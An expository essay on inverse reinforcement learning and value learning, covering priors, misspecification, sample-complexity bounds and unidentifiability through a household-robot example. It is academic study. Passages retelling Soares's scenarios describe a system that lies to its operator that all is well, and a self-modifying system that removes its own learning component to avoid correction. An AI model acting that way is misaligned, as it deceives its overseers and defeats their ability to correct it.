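# Learning values from observed behaviour, and the risk of harm before enough has been learned

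## What the learner observes, what it assumes, and what can go wrong before it has learned

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, mostly their behaviour, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer wrote beforehand. The main argument for it is that written objectives leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in it. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such mishap. A system that learns from behaviour might learn what to avoid without being given a list, but until it has observed enough, it may act on a wrong objective.

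Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room. Newspapers, two mugs and some handwritten letters lie on the table, and a vase stands by the window. The owner has never told the robot which of these things matter to her, but it has stood in the corner for a week and watched her tidy.

A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where every object is, whether it is whole, and where the robot stands. An action is one thing the robot can do from there, such as dropping a letter in the bin. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each possible action a probability. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. The owner's might give one point for a clear table and minus a hundred for a lost letter. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write the reward function as a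 weighted sum, r(s) = θᵀf(s). The term f(s) lists the features of a state s, such as the number of broken vases, and θ holds the weight on each feature, so learning the owner's values means finding θ.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system works out the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start with observed behaviour, assume that it is optimal, and extract a reward function that would explain it. Two of their three algorithms need the person's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is all that a robot watching from a corner could have. Each record of the owner doing the task is called a demonstration. Many reward functions may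 fit the same behaviour, which is a separate problem. Nobody tidies optimally, so the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires only "(nearly) optimal" behaviour.

The term "value function" is used in two ways. In reinforcement learning it means the total reward that a system can expect from some state onwards, which depends on a reward function that somebody has already fixed. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero, which after a few hours of play against itself rated its queen above its knights, but only because queens help to win games. It would sacrifice the queen for a win. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, likewise separates the instrumental expected value of actions from the intrinsic reward of outcomes. People who speak of learning "the human value function" usually mean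 the function that specifies what people value in the first place. From here on, "reward function" refers to that function.

### What the robot assumes before it has seen anything

Suppose the robot considers just two reward functions. Under "surfaces only", the owner wants only a clear table. Under "surfaces and letters", she also wants her letters kept. The robot sees her carry a letter to a drawer across the room, although the bin is right beside her. How much should it learn from that?

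The robot needs a rule for how her choices arise from her values. A common one, which Shah and colleagues also use, is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. People therefore choose almost at random when little is at stake and almost always choose the best option when much is. If the bin is better by one point under "surfaces only", because it saves her the walk, she would use the drawer 27% of the time. If the drawer is better by two points under "surfaces and letters", she would use it 88% of the time. Each letter she puts in the drawer then multiplies the odds in favour of "surfaces and letters" by about 3.3. If the robot initially gave this reward function a probability of 10%, that probability would pass 90% after four letters.

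Everything in that calculation except the four letters was in place before the owner did anything. We call this the initial goal structure, and it has five components: the hypothesis space, the prior, the representation, the model of the human and the default behaviour.

The prior is the probability that the robot gives each candidate reward function before any evidence. With a prior of 1% for "surfaces and letters" instead of 10%, the robot needs six letters to pass 90%. This delay does no serious harm if the robot does nothing rash in the meantime. But if the prior is zero, no number of letters will raise the probability above zero.

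A zero prior amounts to a gap in the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions that the robot treats as possible. If "surfaces and letters" is missing, the robot will explain the walks to the drawer by another reward function in the set, perhaps a fondness for that side of the room, and more letters will only strengthen the wrong explanation. A learner whose assumptions exclude the truth is misspecified. Testing may not expose the gap because, as Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem*, designers who overlook an important dimension of value in the training data are likely to overlook it in the test environment too.

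The representation determines how the robot generalises from one object to another. If it sorts objects by material, it will learn from each newspaper in the bin that paper belongs there, and will put a child's drawing there too. If it treats every object as its own category, it avoids that mistake but learns nothing about one letter from another, and the number of observations it needs grows with the number of things in the house. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier that was supposed to find tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on held-back photographs but badly on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and it had learned to detect brightness instead. He also describes a harder version of the problem, in which the representation changes after training. Programmers use labels that refer to carbon atoms to teach a system to make diamond.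 The system later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its model may then contain nothing that corresponds to "carbon atom".

The robot's model of the human can also be wrong. If the robot takes the owner to be half as decisive as she is, so that both point gaps in the example shrink by half, it needs seven letters instead of four. This kind of error slows learning, but others lead to wrong conclusions: a robot that treats every act as deliberate will count a letter she threw out by accident as evidence that letters are rubbish. The human's false beliefs can also mislead the robot. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can bring the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator, who may be happier with the lie. In the living-room example, the owner smiles at a clear table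 because she does not know that her letters went out with the newspapers. A robot that reads the smile as approval of what actually happened will conclude that she wants her letters thrown out, when she wants them kept.

The last component matters where the robot has no evidence. The owner never goes near the vase by the window, so her behaviour does not show whether she cares about it, and the robot's treatment of the vase depends on its default behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested a case like this in small simulated rooms. Their robot infers preferences from the state in which it finds the room, without watching anyone, assuming that a person who has been acting there has already arranged things to suit herself. An unbroken vase in the middle of the owner's usual route suggests that she has been walking around it.

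The inferring robot was compared with one that followed its literal instruction, one that was also penalised for every change from the initial state, and one that was penalised for making states of the room unreachable. When the vase stood on the owner's natural route, the inferring robot and both penalised robots avoided it. When the vase stood far from her route but on the robot's own, the inferring robot gave it a weight near zero and walked through it, while the penalised robots went round it. This failure depended on the robot knowing where the owner had started. With a uniform prior over her starting points, the robot also considers routes on which she would have broken the vase.

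The same experiments show that a robot can also do harm by trying to leave everything as it is. In a room with a running toy train, the robot penalised for changes broke the train at once so that its position would stay the same. In another room, the owner wanted the train to keep running, which required a fresh battery, but the instruction did not mention this. The inferring robot supplied the battery, and neither penalised robot did. Leaving everything "as it is" is also ambiguous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) distinguishes a baseline in which the agent does nothing from one that refers back to a past state, such as the starting state. If the cat knocks over a plant while the robot stands idle, a robot with the do-nothing baseline leaves the plant on the floor, while one that compares the room with its starting state has a reason to pick it up. The 2019 experiments all used toy rooms,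 with features written by hand and physics that the robot knew in advance, so they show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they would.

### Watching, acting and the time in between

We need to find out how many observations any such robot requires and what it does in the meantime. A learner's sample complexity is the number of observations it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The learning period runs from the robot's first action of its own until its estimate of the reward function is accurate enough to act on. An adverse action is one that is harmful under the owner's true reward function and that the robot takes because it does not know this yet.

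A learner that needs few observations can still do harm before it has learned. A robot that needs only four letters to learn from may burn the first, while a robot that needs four hundred harms nobody if it doesn't touch the letters until it has learned. Taylor and colleagues (2016) discuss guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." This is a very strong guarantee by the ordinary standards of machine learning, but it allows any mistake during that period.

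While the robot only watches from the corner, its errors do no harm. Even if it is quite sure that letters are rubbish, it does not throw them away. This passive watching comes before the learning period and can shorten it, or even eliminate it for objects that the owner handles every day. It helps much less with situations that the robot will face but the owner never does, as with the vase.

Once the robot acts, its actions also change what it can learn. If it throws the letters away, the owner cannot file them, and the robot no longer sees the demonstrations that would have corrected it. But she may take a letter back out of the bin while the robot watches, which is better evidence than a week of watching her tidy, or the robot may ask someone before it touches anything. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the situation as a game in which a human and a robot both receive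 the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. Learning and acting are then a single problem, in which the robot has to weigh what an action would achieve against what it would reveal about the reward.

### Where the worry comes from

The idea of a machine that begins without knowing its own objective goes back at least to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. His target was reinforcement learning. An agent of that type has the goal of maximising expected reward, this is not what people want, and so a very capable one would often work at cross-purposes to them. He proposed "value learners" instead, agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as their designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it. (A utility function scores whole outcomes or histories, where a reward function scores single states.)

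Petersen explains how an agent would choose under a later version of the proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted from Dewey. The agent might be 3% confident in utility function U₁, 17% in U₂ and so on, and for the time being it acts on the weighted average, 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + … . Petersen finds some comfort in this, because an agent whose task is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope would think it fairly probable that the envelope forbids harming people, and so would have little incentive to harm them along the way.

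How well the robot's uncertainty protects the owner depends on the probabilities and scores involved. Suppose that binning a letter scores +1 if she does not care about letters and −100 if she does, and that leaving it on the table scores zero. If the robot thinks there is a 10% probability that she cares, binning scores −9.1 on average, so the robot leaves the letter. At 0.5%, the average is about +0.5, so the robot bins it. The uncertainty protects her only while the robot assigns a probability of roughly 1% or more to her caring, and before it has seen any evidence, that probability is just its prior.

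Soares gave the value learning problem its standard statement four years after Dewey: how could an intelligent machine reliably learn what to value and act as its operators intended? He adds that a machine could understand what they intended and still have no motive to do it. Much of his paper concerns superintelligent systems and rests on argument alone, but two of his scenarios apply to any learner that acts early. In the first, a system unsure which features of the world matter might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. In the second, a system can modify itself. If it mistakenly rates some outcome highly and predicts that further training would lower that rating, it may remove the part of itself that learns, and so never correct the mistake.

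*What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) states the risk most briefly and directly. It considers learning a utility function good enough for an AI system to pursue it better than people could themselves. Shah assumes unlimited data and computing power, then lists the practical problems that this assumption hides. The first is "Attempting to use the utility function to choose actions before it has converged". He does not develop the point, because he was asking at that stage whether the learning could succeed even with unlimited data.

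No single kind of evidence can settle both how long a learner takes to learn and what harm it does in the meantime. A proof can give a number of observations that holds for every learner and owner who meet its assumptions, but it can't show that a real owner meets them. An experimenter who writes the true reward function, as Shah and colleagues did, can tell exactly when the robot has gone against it, though only for rooms with a handful of features. Systems in use deal with real people in real houses, but nobody has those people's reward functions on paper, and often nobody knows what assumptions the system started with. An observer can therefore record a harmful act without being able to tell whether the system would have avoided it after more observations.

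## Theory: how the starting assumptions set the number of observations needed

If a learner is considering only two candidate reward functions, the number of observations it needs is simple enough to calculate by hand. Larger problems require harder mathematics, but much of the answer still takes the form of the amount the learner has left to find out divided by the amount it learns from one observation.

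### Counting the evidence between two candidates

Call the owner's true reward function R₁ and its only rival R₂. The robot starts with some odds in favour of R₁, and by Bayes' rule each thing it sees her do changes them:

new odds = old odds × P(what she did | R₁) / P(what she did | R₂)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If her choices are independent of one another, given her values, the robot multiplies by one such ratio for every observation. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

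log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio₁ + log ratio₂ + … + log ratioₙ

Some of these terms are negative, because people sometimes pick the worse option. When R₁ is true, though, the terms are positive on average, and their average D is the information per observation. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.) After n observations the sum comes to about nD, so the robot reaches its target odds when

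n ≈ (log target odds − log prior odds) / D

Under the Boltzmann model from the living-room example, a person who faces two options one point apart picks the better one 73% of the time. If R₂ ranks the options the other way round, it predicts 27%. Each time she picks the option that R₁ favours, the odds in favour of R₁ rise by a factor of about 2.7, which adds 1 to the log odds. The log odds fall by 1 when she picks the other option. The average gain is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 nats per observation.

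Suppose the robot should reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the truth before it acts. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so from even odds it needs 4.6/0.46, or 10 observations. If it starts at 1,000 to 1 against the truth, it needs another 6.9 nats of evidence, which brings the total to 25 observations. If it starts at a million to 1 against, it needs 40.

| Odds at the start | Options one point apart | Options half a point apart | One point apart, but only one situation in 100 separates the candidates |
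|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 38 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 to 1 against the truth | 25 | 94 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 against the truth | 40 | 150 | 4,000 |

The last column covers a robot that mostly sees actions both candidates predict equally well. If the owner clears away 99 newspapers for every letter, only the letters help the robot distinguish the candidates, because each newspaper has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the log odds.

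The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the prior probability of the true values shrinks, so making that probability a thousand times smaller adds 15 observations. If it is zero, no number of observations is enough. The number also grows in proportion to the rarity of informative situations, so it is multiplied by a hundred when they become a hundred times rarer. A designer who wants a fast learner will therefore usually gain more by arranging for informative situations to come up than by refining the prior.

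The middle column shows how near-indifference affects the number of observations needed. For a gap of g points, the information per observation is g·tanh(g/2), which is close to g²/2 when the gap is small, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number needed. At a gap of a tenth of a point, the robot needs over 900 observations even if it starts at 50:50 odds.

These figures are all averages. A robot that starts at even odds has odds of 100 to 1 or better after ten observations only about 47% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes 25 observations. In the living room, four letters were enough partly because the owner happened to put all of them in the drawer. An owner who uses the drawer 88% of the time gives the robot 0.83 nats per letter on average, so it would need a little over five letters. Each choice is also counted as independent evidence. If the owner files letters out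 of habit, the tenth adds less information than the first, and a robot that ignores this will be overconfident.

If the robot thinks N reward functions equally likely, the true one starts at odds of 1 to N − 1, and the number of observations needed grows with log N, provided that no rival resembles the true one too closely. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, describe a formal result of this kind by Joshi and colleagues. The learner sees m questions, each with one correct answer, and knows that the true reward function belongs to a finite set. With high probability, its share of wrong answers is at most of order (log of the size of the set)/m, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the number of demonstrations it needs for the same accuracy.

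### When the learner does not know how the world works

In the cases so far, the robot knew what each option would lead to. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies nearly the opposite case. The learner has the expert's entire policy from the start and knows that it is optimal, but must estimate from samples where each action leads. There are n states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state.

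For each state and each action the expert avoids there, the learner calculates a vector F, which is the expected discounted future visits to every state under the expert's action minus those under the avoided action. A reward function R explains the expert's policy if F·R, the reward she gains by choosing her action over the avoided one, is never negative. Setting R to zero everywhere always passes this test but is useless, so Komanduru and Honorio require a positive margin β. They scale R so that the absolute values of its entries add up to one, and assume that some such R makes every F·R at least β.

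With that margin, on the order of (n²/β²)·log(nk) samples are enough for the learner to find a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. This number varies with the inverse square of the margin, for the same reason that the half-point column above is four times the one-point column. As β shrinks to zero, the number grows without limit. The full formula also contains a factor of 1/α. In the proof, one action leads from the starting state to every other state with probability at least α. Those probabilities add up to one, so α can't exceed 1/n, and the full expression grows at least as fast as n³ as n increases.

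The number of samples needed is large even for tiny problems. For five states, five actions and a β of about 0.0032, the formula without its constants gives roughly 8 million. In simulations on thirty such random problems, Komanduru and Honorio's method succeeded almost every time soon after the sample size passed the number their theorem requires. Given the same samples, Ng and Russell's linear-programming method from 2000 succeeded far less often.

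An upper bound of this sort says how many samples are enough for one method. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then asked how many any method must have. They built families of two-action problems that each call for a different reward function but produce nearly the same data. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well anyone can tell such problems apart:

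P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log N

Here N is the number of problems in the family and I is the information in the data about which one is real. The main case has n problems, so the learner needs about log n nats. Each sampled step supplies only around 1/n of a nat, so learning takes about n log n steps, which is the Bayesian count in another form.

In the construction behind the n log n figure, the margin β shrinks roughly as 1/n^1.5. For a margin that small, the 2019 formula gives a sufficient number of observations of order n⁵ log n, about n⁴ times the necessary number, so the true dependence on the number of states remains quite open.

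Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed a gap of this kind for a different task. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they had the learner estimate the whole set of compatible ones. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimate has accuracy ε if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart within ε of it in the estimated set, and the other way round. The learner can query any action in any state at any time step and see where it leads. For S states, A actions and tasks of H steps, there are problems on which no learner can reach accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ from fewer queries, on average, than order

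(H³SA/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S)

If the effects of actions do not change from one time step to the next, H² replaces H³.

The factor A arises because the learner must check every action that the expert avoids, in case one leads somewhere better than it seems. The S inside the bracket comes from estimating the chance of reaching each possible next state, and the S outside comes from doing so in every state. Small errors in these estimates add up over the remaining steps, which accounts for H². The third H appears when the learner has to repeat this work for every time step.

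With constants included, a world of 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, whose workings stay the same over time, takes at least 49,000 queries for an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and a confidence of 99%. Doubling the number of states raises this to 161,000. Halving ε or doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of queries, while raising the confidence to 99.99% increases it by only about a third.

Metelli and colleagues also showed that querying every action in every state equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so cleverer sampling can help little in the worst case. But their learner needs either a simulator or people who will tolerate a lot of damage, because in a real house it would have to drop the vase repeatedly to find out what happens.

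A stricter assumption about the reward can also make it harder to learn. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the reward may depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to one of two outcomes slightly more than half the time. If the learner estimates that chance as slightly below half, it infers the opposite preference between the outcomes. The set of rewards compatible with the estimate then differs from the true set by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the estimate. Komanduru and Honorio's margin β excludes such close cases, but a robot can't assume that its owner never faces one.

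### Describing rewards by features

Learning a separate reward for every state takes too many observations to be practical in a house. Suppose the living room contains 20 objects, each either in its place or not. The room then has 2²⁰ states, about a million. If each state's reward can take one of ten levels, the robot has to fill a table of about a million entries. Each either-or choice the owner makes provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the right table takes at least about 3.5 million choices.

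Under the weighted sum r(s) = θᵀf(s), with one feature for each object, only 20 weights remain. If each weight also has ten levels, the minimum falls to 67 choices. The minimum is higher if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, but it now depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The robot needs fewer choices because it assumes that a misplaced mug is equally bad regardless of the state of the other objects.

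Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards of this form, the mismatch between the learned behaviour and the expert's falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate, so making the weights ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate when the model is correct and the effects of actions are certain.

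Their upper bound holds even when the model is wrong, but it then covers only the excess error, the part above the error of the best fit that the features allow. More demonstrations do not reduce the error of the best fit itself. For example, the robot that sorts objects by material has one feature for all paper. Suppose nine papers in ten are newspapers, which the owner throws away, and the tenth is a letter, which she keeps. The best single weight scores binning paper 2.2 points above keeping it, because that difference reproduces the 90% the robot has seen. More weeks of watching make the estimate of 2.2 more exact, but a robot that acts on it still bins every letter.

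### Choosing what to observe

When informative situations are rare, a learner may need many observations to see one, so it makes sense to bring them about. Someone could move the vase from the window onto the owner's usual path, and her next walk across the room would show whether she steps round it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The learner has a set of environments that share one reward function but differ in how actions work or where things start. It chooses an environment, observes the expert doing the task there, updates its estimate and chooses again. The goal is a reward function that would produce good behaviour in all of the environments.

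The learner chooses an environment based on how much it could still learn there. Villin and colleagues measure this by how strongly the best behaviour in that environment would change if the weights changed slightly. If changing some combination of weights would leave the best behaviour the same, demonstrations from that environment contain no information about that combination. The learner keeps a running total of what it has learned about each combination and picks the environment that adds most where the total is low. These calculations are unreliable while its estimate of the weights is poor, so it first visits every environment in turn.

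After the warm-up, the worst shortfall across the environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The guaranteed bound on this shortfall depends on how many weight combinations the environments can reveal. If the learner instead keeps visiting all environments in turn, the bound grows with the number of environments, which makes it looser when many of them are near-duplicates.

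In a test with 100 small mazes, active choice without any warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up, which the proof covers, caught up after about 60. When all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them did not help. The algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal walled off, the simulated expert wandered at random, so the learner could infer that she valued all the reachable squares equally.

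These savings depend on generous assumptions. The learner knows the right features and how decisive the expert is. If it is wrong about her decisiveness, it makes an extra error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of the assumed optimum. The experts in the experiments were programs in worlds of at most 49 states. A household would also have to let someone rearrange the furniture to teach the robot.

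### Learning only what is acceptable

A robot may be able to avoid harm without learning the reward function, by picking an acceptable action each time. Hanneke and colleagues study this easier goal for language models. A fixed model writes k answers to each prompt, and each answer has a chance of at least γ of being good. The learner trains on m prompts, with every answer marked good or bad. Given a new prompt and k new answers, it must pick a good one with an error probability of at most ε.

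Whether any finite number of observations m can suffice depends on what the paper calls the alignment dimension of the hypothesis space. Suppose a household robot could do either of two things with each of d objects. There are 2ᵈ ways to label one action right and the other wrong for every object. If the hypothesis space contains a reward function to match each of those patterns, then the robot can't infer anything about some of the objects from what it learns about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which this can happen.

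A robot that sorts everything into five categories, and assumes that each category belongs either in the bin or in the drawer, has an alignment dimension of five. If it allows every object its own independent rule and the supply of new objects is unlimited, the dimension is infinite. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can reach any desired accuracy from a finite number of prompts if the dimension is finite, and that no learner can do so for every case if it is infinite. When the dimension is d, on the order of (k²/ε)·(d + log(1/δ)) prompts are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of answers per prompt, k, must be around (1/γ)·log(2/ε) to make it likely that at least one is good. With γ at 20% and ε at 5%, that means 19 answers per prompt.

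One of their examples applies directly to harm before learning. Suppose every candidate reward function accepts the first of two answers, and the candidates disagree about the second in every possible way. Learning the reward function is then impossible, because each new prompt adds a new unknown. Yet the alignment dimension is zero, and the learner needs no training data, because it can take the first answer whenever it is available. A learner that fits a reward function to its data and picks the highest-scoring answer may choose the bad answer on every prompt it has not seen. In the living room, leaving a letter on the table could serve as the first answer, if the robot is right that no owner would mind.

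A rule that only takes answers acceptable under every remaining hypothesis can also get stuck. Hanneke and colleagues construct a hypothesis space of dimension one in which no answer to a new prompt meets that condition, even though a different learner would succeed.

Their theorem applies when rewards are either good or bad and the hypothesis space contains the truth. The question remains open for the data language-model developers usually collect, in which a person says which of two answers is better.

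### What the numbers count

The sample sizes above cannot be compared with one another, because "observation" means something different in almost every result.

| Result | One observation is | What the learner has beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian count | One choice between two options | Both candidates, a prior, a model of the human, the effects of each option |
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper bound of 2019 | One sampled transition | The expert's whole policy, a margin β |
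| Komanduru and Honorio, lower bound of 2021 | One step of a sampled trajectory | The expert's whole policy |
| Metelli and colleagues | One query of an action in a state | The expert's whole policy, in the main result |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | One demonstration | The features |
| Villin and colleagues | One demonstration in an environment of the learner's choosing | The features, the expert's decisiveness, the environments |
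| Hanneke and colleagues | One prompt with k marked answers | A hypothesis space that contains the truth |

Specialists can get this wrong too. Metelli and colleagues describe the n log n bound as a number of trajectories, but in Komanduru and Honorio's derivation it is the length of a single trajectory. The three results that start from the expert's whole policy measure how much data is needed to learn how the world works, not how long someone would have to watch a person.

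Only the Bayesian count depends on a prior. The other guarantees hold even in the worst case their assumptions allow, so a learner whose prior happens to favour the right answer may need far fewer observations than they imply.

A single total can also hide how much of the data comes from watching and how much from acting. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), on learning to imitate an expert, counts the expert's trajectories separately from the learner's own online episodes. The learner can do harm only during the online episodes.

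## Theory: when no number of observations is enough

If two reward functions predict the same behaviour, D, the information per observation, is zero, and the robot's odds between them will not change however long it watches. This can happen with the standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that uses these methods can also become very sure of a wrong answer, with no sign of the error.

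### Different values, same behaviour

Suppose the owner puts every letter in the drawer, and the robot assumes that she always does what is best by her own values. A reward function that gives the drawer 1 point and the bin 0 explains this. So does one that gives the drawer 100 points, or 0.01. Even a reward function that is zero everywhere explains it, because every action is then equally good. Infinitely many reward functions fit, and watching her sort more letters will not rule any of them out, so her reward function is said to be unidentifiable.

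The robot can rule out the zero function by assuming that the owner would sometimes use the bin if she liked it as much as the drawer. But it still won't know where she would want her letters if the drawer jammed. The drawer, the table and the bin might be worth 3, 2 and −100 points to her, or 3, −100 and 2, and the drawer is best either way. An owner who makes mistakes would reveal more about her preferences here. Under the Boltzmann model, she would leave 27% of her letters on the table in the first case and put 27% of them in the bin in the second.

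*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly what stays ambiguous when the robot has unlimited data. If the owner follows the Boltzmann model, the robot can still be wrong only about when a reward arrives and which of an action's possible outcomes earns it. As long as the robot acts in the same room, under the same physics and with the same patience as the owner, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. These errors are therefore harmless in that setting, but they can do damage in a new task.

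The ambiguity about outcomes arises, for example, when the owner tosses letters at the open drawer from her chair. Half land in the drawer and half on the floor, and she leaves each letter where it lands. A letter in the drawer may be worth 2 points to her and a letter on the floor nothing, or the other way round. A toss is worth 1 point on average in both cases, so she behaves identically. A robot that never misses would put every letter in the drawer under the first reward function and every letter on the floor under the second.

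Timing causes similar trouble. People usually care less about later rewards, and standard models represent this with a discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the owner's factor is 0.9. She can take a letter straight to the drawer, which is worth nothing, or stop at her desk to read it first, which is worth 1 point. Under a second reward function, stopping at the desk loses 89 points and walking from there to the drawer gains 100. With her discount factor, the detour is worth −89 + 0.9 × 100 = 1 point, the same as before. A robot that uses this second function with a factor of 0.88 gets −89 + 88 = −1 and skips the desk.

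Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the physics or the discount factor, however small, allows disagreements of this kind. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to a maximum of 1. Reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 in the new task. This is a worst-case result. In the desk example, the rival needs a penalty of 89 and a reward of 100 to hide a preference worth one point, and a prior that favours modest rewards would give it little weight. Watching the owner in enough different rooms can also rule out such rivals, if she acts optimally in them.

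### Values or mistakes?

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a robot could work out both at once. They represent her skill and all her biases by a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. In their argument, the robot already knows her policy perfectly, so watching her further can't teach it anything. It has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) is that policy.

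Far too many pairs of values and decision rule fit the same behaviour. Suppose the owner files 88% of her letters and bins the rest. She may value filing two points more than binning and choose by the Boltzmann rule. Or she may value binning two points more and follow the same rule in reverse, so that she usually picks what she likes less. Both pairs predict 88%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every letter, and a robot that starts at even odds is still at even odds after ten thousand letters.

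Armstrong and Mindermann describe other degenerate pairs. One combines a reward function of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the owner's policy. In another, the reward function gives a point to whatever she does, so by definition she never makes a mistake, even when she throws a letter away by accident.

A robot can't avoid this problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the robot follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. Suppose a letter scores 1 in the right place and −1 in the wrong one, so the largest loss is 2 points per letter. A robot that tosses a coin for each letter loses 1 point on average whichever place is right, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

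The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

A short program can compute the owner's policy from any pair that fits, by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, since each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. Adding two minus signs turns any pair into its opposite, with all values reversed, so a preference for simplicity can't separate the owner's values from their exact negative.

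The pair that people would call reasonable is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change with how the question is worded. Suppose all this takes 100 extra bits. A simplicity prior that halves a pair's probability with each extra bit then makes a degenerate pair about 10³⁰ times as probable as the reasonable one, and observing more behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

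Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture, and they support it with examples. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it, only on using a programming language in which a short piece of code can express a reversal.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody seriously thinks the owner is trying to lose her letters. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often reach the same verdict, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some can be quite modest. If the robot assumes that the owner is more likely to choose what she prefers than what she doesn't, it can rule out the reversed pair, and every letter counts as evidence again. It still can't rule out the pair under which she never makes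 mistakes, so it needs a further assumption about how to recognise an accident.

Another reply is to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and three co-authors fit the planner to behaviour instead of writing it by hand. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe this approach, the planner can start out as noisily rational and then adapt to the person's behaviour, or it can learn from tasks where somebody supplies the right answer. Both versions still need an assumption, either that people are close to noisily rational or that somebody already knows what people want in some tasks. According to Skalse and Abate, the 2019 study also ran into significant practical difficulties.

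If the robot does know the owner's bias, it may learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021). A person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away, whichever reward she prefers, so D is zero. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the robot learns which one it is. The study also found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

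Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the philosophical version of the argument. A person who picks one option over another may be acting on a conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and the record of her choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri argues that a designer can't solve this problem by assuming a framework, for instance that people have utility functions, and using the data to fill in the numbers, because the framework is itself a claim about values. He also thinks this claim is false, because on Isaiah Berlin's view some values have no common measure. Berlin's view is contested, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't depend on it, and already shows that the designer's assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data.

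### Confidence in the wrong answer

A misspecified learner has the opposite trouble. Its odds move quickly, towards something false.

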